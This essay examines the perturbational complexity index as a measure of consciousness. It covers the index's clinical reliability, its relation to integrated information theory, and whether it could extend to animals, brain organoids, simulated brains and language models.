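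One of the Moscow patients, a 34-year-old woman, was in a vegetative state nine months after suffering brain damage from lack of oxygen. Her PCI was 0.56, about the average for a healthy person who is awake. Six months later she was still in a vegetative state. She may have been conscious the whole time, or her brain may have responded in a complex way without her having any experience. We can't use PCI to decide between these explanations, because its reliability is what is in question.

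I still think a high score is strong evidence, since researchers have repeatedly found it in people who turned out to be conscious and not in sleepers or anaesthetised volunteers who reported no experience. It should change how doctors treat a patient even if it isn't proof. Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest trying brain-computer interfaces with vegetative patients who score high. If some of them managed to communicate, that would provide the missing confirmation that they are conscious.

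A low score shows much less than a high one, and it would be a serious mistake to treat it as proof that the patient is unconscious. Across the Milan and Moscow studies, three of 50 minimally conscious patients scored low although their behaviour showed some awareness. Technical failures can also lower the score. A pulse over damaged cortex may produce no response, and 13 of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients showed none. Researchers therefore try several sites and keep the highest score, but half the Moscow patients had only one site tested because of injury or fatigue.

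The pulse might also affect the brain partly through the senses. The coil clicks, and if a patient hears it, the EEG will include the brain's reaction to the sound. The Moscow team played masking noise through earphones to prevent this. Sensory reactions are unlikely to explain the main results, though, because people dreaming under ketamine are cut off from their surroundings and still have complex responses to the pulse.

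The calibration also has to cover more kinds of unresponsiveness. The trial protocol *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025) identifies only one earlier human TMS-EEG study of dexmedetomidine, a common sedative. In that study, the drug strengthened responses to stimulation at the front of the cortex but not further back. The drug's effect on complexity was still unknown.

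### Recent results

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended or reinterpreted PCI. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) used a different mathematical method to analyse the brain's responses to the pulse, and found that these responses varied along fewer dimensions in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people. This agrees with the PCI results, but comparing injured with healthy brains can't separate the effects of unconsciousness from those of the injury.

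Ziemann and colleagues describe experiments in which a pulse to the precuneus, near the back of the brain, caused an unusually strong local response in patients with Alzheimer's disease, but the response spread poorly to the rest of that region's network. Signals travelled normally in another network, which links frontal and parietal areas. These patients were conscious, so poor spread from a single site doesn't by itself mean that a patient has lost consciousness.

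Other researchers want to measure complexity without the pulse, which would make testing cheaper and easier. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) does this. If this approach proves as accurate as PCI, hospitals won't need the magnetic equipment to screen patients. That result wouldn't refute the argument about the clocks, because a measure can be a reliable sign of consciousness without showing that the brain's parts influence one another. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) still argues for stimulation, on the grounds that similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness.

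PCI has become a reference for newer measures. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), which links conscious states to how far the brain's activity is from equilibrium, uses PCI scores from earlier studies. Agreement with PCI is encouraging, but if PCI is wrong about certain patients, a measure that matches it will be wrong about them too.

### Does PCI support integrated information theory?

IIT helped Massimini and Tononi decide what to look for. If sleeping brains had responded to the pulse in the same way as waking ones, the result would have cast serious doubt on the theory. However, PCI does not measure Φ. Researchers measure PCI by stimulating a few places on the cortex, whereas calculating Φ requires every possible disturbance of every part of the system. It also requires finding the system's weakest link, which PCI does not.

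The results are also compatible with rival theories. Global workspace theory, for example, predicts that signals will stop spreading widely when consciousness disappears. Casali's paper cites workspace theorists, alongside Tononi, for the idea that consciousness depends on specialised areas interacting as a whole. Tononi and Gerald Edelman had linked consciousness to this kind of complexity in 1998, before Tononi published IIT. PCI also doesn't help decide whether the front or the back of the cortex matters more, since stimulating either gives similar scores.

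A network could even have a high PCI and zero Φ. If its signals travel only forwards, a pulse at one end could still set off a widespread and varied response, but according to current versions of IIT, the network has no integrated information because it has no feedback loops. PCI could be an excellent guide to which patients are conscious even if IIT is wrong about why they are conscious.

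## Animals and computers: extending the measure beyond humans

Doctors can use PCI without knowing why it works, because every patient has a human brain. Why it works matters more for an octopus or a computer, because we have to decide which features of the human brain to look for. Massimini and Tononi discuss these cases in chapter eight, "The World View of Consciousness". According to the longest review on Goodreads, they describe what several philosophers thought about animals, then examine behaviour and brain size as guides to consciousness. Massimini's 2016 article follows the same plan.

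### The chart

Massimini asks us to imagine a chart whose horizontal axis runs from humans through apes, other mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and invertebrates to mushrooms, plants, bacteria, stones, telephones and computers. The height of the line shows how much "primary consciousness" each has. This is the capacity for the simplest experiences, such as hearing waves on a beach or feeling pain in a burnt fingertip, and doesn't include reflection or self-awareness.

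Descartes thought animals were mechanisms like clocks, so he would have drawn consciousness as a huge peak for humans and zero for everything else. Massimini objects that a one-year-old who walks and plays but can't yet talk would also get zero, then suddenly become conscious a few months later. Montaigne, who wondered whether he was playing with his cat or she with him, would have drawn an almost level line across the animals. Peter Singer puts the drop between prawns and oysters. Massimini thinks people will keep disagreeing this widely until they have a principle for recognising consciousness, because they now rely on analogy and sympathy.

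### Parrots, bees and chess computers

Behaviour seems a reasonable place to start, and some animals do remarkable things. Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg trained for about thirty years, learned 150 words, counted to six and understood "same", "different" and "zero". When he was tired he said "wanna go back". An octopus in an aquarium watched its neighbour open a jar of food and copied the movements as soon as it had its own jar. Bees dance to tell each other where food is. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun, and each extra 75 milliseconds of waggling indicates about another 100 metres.

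But a satnav also gives directions, and in words. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another IBM computer, Watson, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Massimini would rate all three at zero, along with headphones and lawnmowers, but then asks why we are so certain. He answers that we know these machines apply our rules very quickly. But a bee may be applying rules too, which it got from its genes.

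People also do complicated things without being aware of them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give the examples of typing fast and adjusting the grip of a hand, and ask whether a bee navigating a maze is more like a person deliberating or a person typing.

Behaviour is still some evidence of consciousness. We share ancestors with parrots, and their brains are made of the same kinds of cells as ours, so when they behave like us, the cause is more likely to be similar. We know what causes a chess program's behaviour, and it is quite different from what causes ours. Slides from the National Academies warn that we can wrongly credit something with consciousness because it looks like us, or wrongly deny it because it looks different.

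### Bigger brains

The other obvious guide is brain size. Massimini gives the brain weights of various animals, along with their encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain weight divided by the brain weight expected for a mammal of its size. Expected brain weight rises with roughly the two-thirds power of body weight, so an animal eight times as heavy should have a brain about four times as heavy.

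| Animal | Brain weight | EQ |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | 7 kg | 0.26 |
| Elephant | 5 kg | 1.8 |
| Dolphin | 1.5 kg | 5.5 |
| Human | 1.4 kg | 6.5 |
| Dog | 80 g | 1.2 |
| Parrot | 6 g | 1 |
| Hamster | 1 g | 0.6 |

The correction ranks humans first, which may explain its appeal, but it also ranks the sperm whale below the hamster. Massimini points out that the EQ penalises large animals, ignores the number of neurons and applies only to mammals, so the parrot's score means little.

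Counting neurons doesn't solve the problem either, as the cerebellum shows. Massimini says the elephant has 20 billion neurons, but Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion in 2014, three times as many as in a human brain. The newer count strengthens his argument, because almost 98% of those neurons were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex, about a third as many as in ours.

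Massimini's comparison of dogs and octopuses also needs correcting. He gives the dog 160 million neurons and the octopus 300 million. In 2017 Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found about 530 million in a dog's cortex alone, while the usual figure for the octopus is 500 million, from J. Z. Young's 1963 count. By these figures the dog has more neurons, but that doesn't answer Massimini's main question. We don't know whether the octopus's neurons, at least two thirds of which are in its arms, work together like those of our cortex or separately like those of our cerebellum.

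### Testing animals and brain tissue

Once a measure has passed its tests on humans, Massimini would try it on other brains, such as a parrot's or an octopus's. He admits that this sounds risky but asks whether relying on behaviour or neuron counts is any safer.

So far, researchers have tested the measure mostly in rodents. Alessandro Arena, Johan Storm and colleagues (2021) stimulated the brains of rats through implanted electrodes instead of a magnetic coil. The responses were complex when the rats were awake and much simpler under propofol or sevoflurane. Matias Cavelli, Tononi and colleagues (2023) found that complexity in rats and mice was lower in NREM sleep than in waking or REM sleep, as it is in humans. Low scores again coincided with neurons falling silent after the pulse.

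These results suggest that rodent and human brains lose complexity in the same way. They can't confirm that rats dream, because a rat can't report a dream when it wakes. We also can't put rats and people on one scale, because the rodent experiments used different electrodes, a different kind of pulse and, in Cavelli's case, a different formula. The human threshold of 0.31 therefore doesn't apply to rodents. To test an octopus, researchers would first have to decide where to stimulate it, since it has no cortex.

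Brain tissue outside the body is an even harder case. Mattia D'Andola and colleagues (2018) adapted PCI to slices of cortex in a dish and used drugs that reduced sleep-like activity to make the slices' responses more complex. This helps explain what PCI detects in a whole brain, but hardly anyone would conclude that the slices had become conscious. Andrea Lavazza and Massimini suggested in 2018 that researchers could use a similar measure on cerebral organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Researchers could not check the result against a report of experience, since an organoid cannot give one.

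Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting most of one hemisphere, which leaves a large piece of cortex alive but isolated. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Massimini have asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", conscious but unable to receive or send any signal. Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues reported in 2025 that the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake, even years after the operation. This makes an island of awareness less likely in these children, though slow waves are only indirect evidence.

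### Why a simulated brain would feel almost nothing

The book is much more definite about computers than Massimini's article. On pages 158 and 159, which the Goodreads reviewer transcribes, Massimini and Tononi imagine software that simulates the neurons and synapses of a human brain in detail. Functionalists, who think that a mental state depends on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, would say that the software is conscious. Massimini and Tononi disagree because "the brain is real, but a simulation of the brain is virtual". They add that a simulated black hole doesn't bend space and time.

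The black hole example proves little by itself, because a simulated calculator really adds and a simulated chess player really plays chess. Each side can choose an example that suits it, but they disagree about whether consciousness is more like gravity or addition.

IIT does offer a reason for choosing the comparison with gravity. It calculates Φ from physical parts and their effects on one another. In a brain, a neuron acts directly on thousands of others. In a conventional computer, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory. The processor fetches a few numbers, does some arithmetic, stores the results and moves on to the next neuron. The numbers never act on each other directly, and each transistor affects only a few others. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would therefore break down into many parts with hardly any causal structure of their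 own, whatever software it ran. This is why Tononi and Koch conclude that even a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing".

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Tononi, Koch and colleagues designed a tiny network of on/off units and a basic computer that could reproduce everything the network did. When they applied IIT to both, the network formed one complex, while the computer split into several small ones. Programming the computer to simulate something else made no difference. The example shows that the conclusion follows from the theory, at least for a toy computer, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

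IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a chip whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are. In the Italian summary of his lecture, Massimini imagines machines that copy the brain's circuits and asks whether we will have made just a "useful zombie" or something that feels. In the English summary, the same question is about future artificial intelligence in general. Under IIT these are different questions, because copying the brain's circuits might create experience in hardware but would not in software.

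This also explains how Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, could expect someone to build a conscious machine "eventually", while Koch later denied in *The Feeling of Life Itself* that any programmed computer will ever be conscious. Both claims can be true if the conscious machine isn't an ordinary computer.

Their old test for such a machine is harder to reconcile with the later view. In Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness*, Koch and Tononi proposed asking a computer whether something in a picture was out of place, a simple puzzle they thought only a conscious machine could solve. By 2014 they were listing this ability, recognising whether a scene makes sense, among the things people seem to do unconsciously. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 explained what was odd about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. Under IIT, no test of this kind could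 work, because a computer that behaves exactly like a person may still feel nothing.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, challenges this view in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with variations on a well-known thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with an electronic device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. You notice nothing and behave as before. They continue until no neurons are left, and at every stage you say that you feel fine and that the sky still looks blue. If you end up unconscious, either your experience vanished when they replaced one particular neuron, or it faded while you kept insisting that it hadn't, and both seem hard to believe.

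IIT's defenders can reply that your experience survives if each device is a separate object wired to its neighbours like the original neuron, because this preserves the causal structure. If the devices only relay signals to a central computer that calculates all the responses, both that structure and your experience disappear.

The reply is consistent, but it means accepting the most troubling part of the objection. In the second case, you would still sincerely describe a blue sky, with the same signals reaching your mouth, after you had stopped seeing anything. So what you say about your experience would not depend on whether you have any. Shanahan sees a tension here in how IIT treats self-knowledge, but he doesn't reject the theory outright or set out to defend functionalism.

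In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned a related worry into an argument about evidence. Given a network with feedback loops, one can design a larger network without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs over any limited period. According to IIT, the network with loops may be conscious, but the one without them can't be. Since their outputs are identical, no experiment that relies on what subjects say or do could show that IIT is right about them. Defenders reply that we can test the theory on human brains and then extend it, as we do with other theories. That is reasonable, but tests on brains don't separate causal structure from function very well, since the two normally change together in a brain.

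Functionalism also has implausible consequences. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, a large group of clerks working through a brain simulation with pencil and paper would create a mind that sees blue skies. Both views are counterintuitive, and PCI doesn't support one over the other.

### Language models

Language models can discuss their supposed feelings at length, which gives the disagreement more practical importance. A 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness drawn from several neuroscientific theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. They left out IIT because they assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

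IIT applies to a computer's chips, not to the program they run. People sometimes argue that IIT rules out consciousness in language models because signals pass through a model's layers in only one direction as it produces each word. But those layers are part of the program, and adding feedback loops to them wouldn't rewire the chips. In a 2025 study, Jingkai Li calculated Φ from language models' internal representations and found no significant sign of consciousness. Because those representations are also part of the program, neither this result nor a high value would show whether the computer was conscious by IIT's standards.

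In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) expects that we will soon have systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we won't know which theories are right. IIT's implications for today's computers are unusually clear, but they are only as reliable as the theory itself.

### Giving a machine a pulse

Interpreting a PCI score from a computer would still require a theory of consciousness. Jennifer Goldman, Alain Destexhe and colleagues (2023) came close to measuring such a score when they simulated activity across a whole human brain and stimulated the model with virtual pulses. The responses were more complex when the model was in a state resembling wakefulness than in one resembling sleep. A more detailed simulation could presumably score as high as an awake person. A functionalist might treat that score as evidence of consciousness, but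 according to IIT the computer would still have almost none.

Researchers could disturb the hardware instead, but then they would have to choose which components to disturb, which to record and for how long. In humans they use the first 300 milliseconds after the disturbance because that suits the speed of the cortex, but a processor completes hundreds of millions of steps in that time.

A short program can also produce a complex response. Many computers use hash functions, which scramble data, to check whether a file has been altered. Changing a single binary digit of the input changes about half of the output digits, in a pattern that is almost impossible to compress. This response is complex by PCI's standards, but few people would think a hash function has experiences.

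Researchers calibrated PCI against people's reports of experience, so to calibrate it for machines, they would need machines whose reports they could trust. A language model learned to talk about experience from human writing, so we would expect it to report experiences whether or not it had any.
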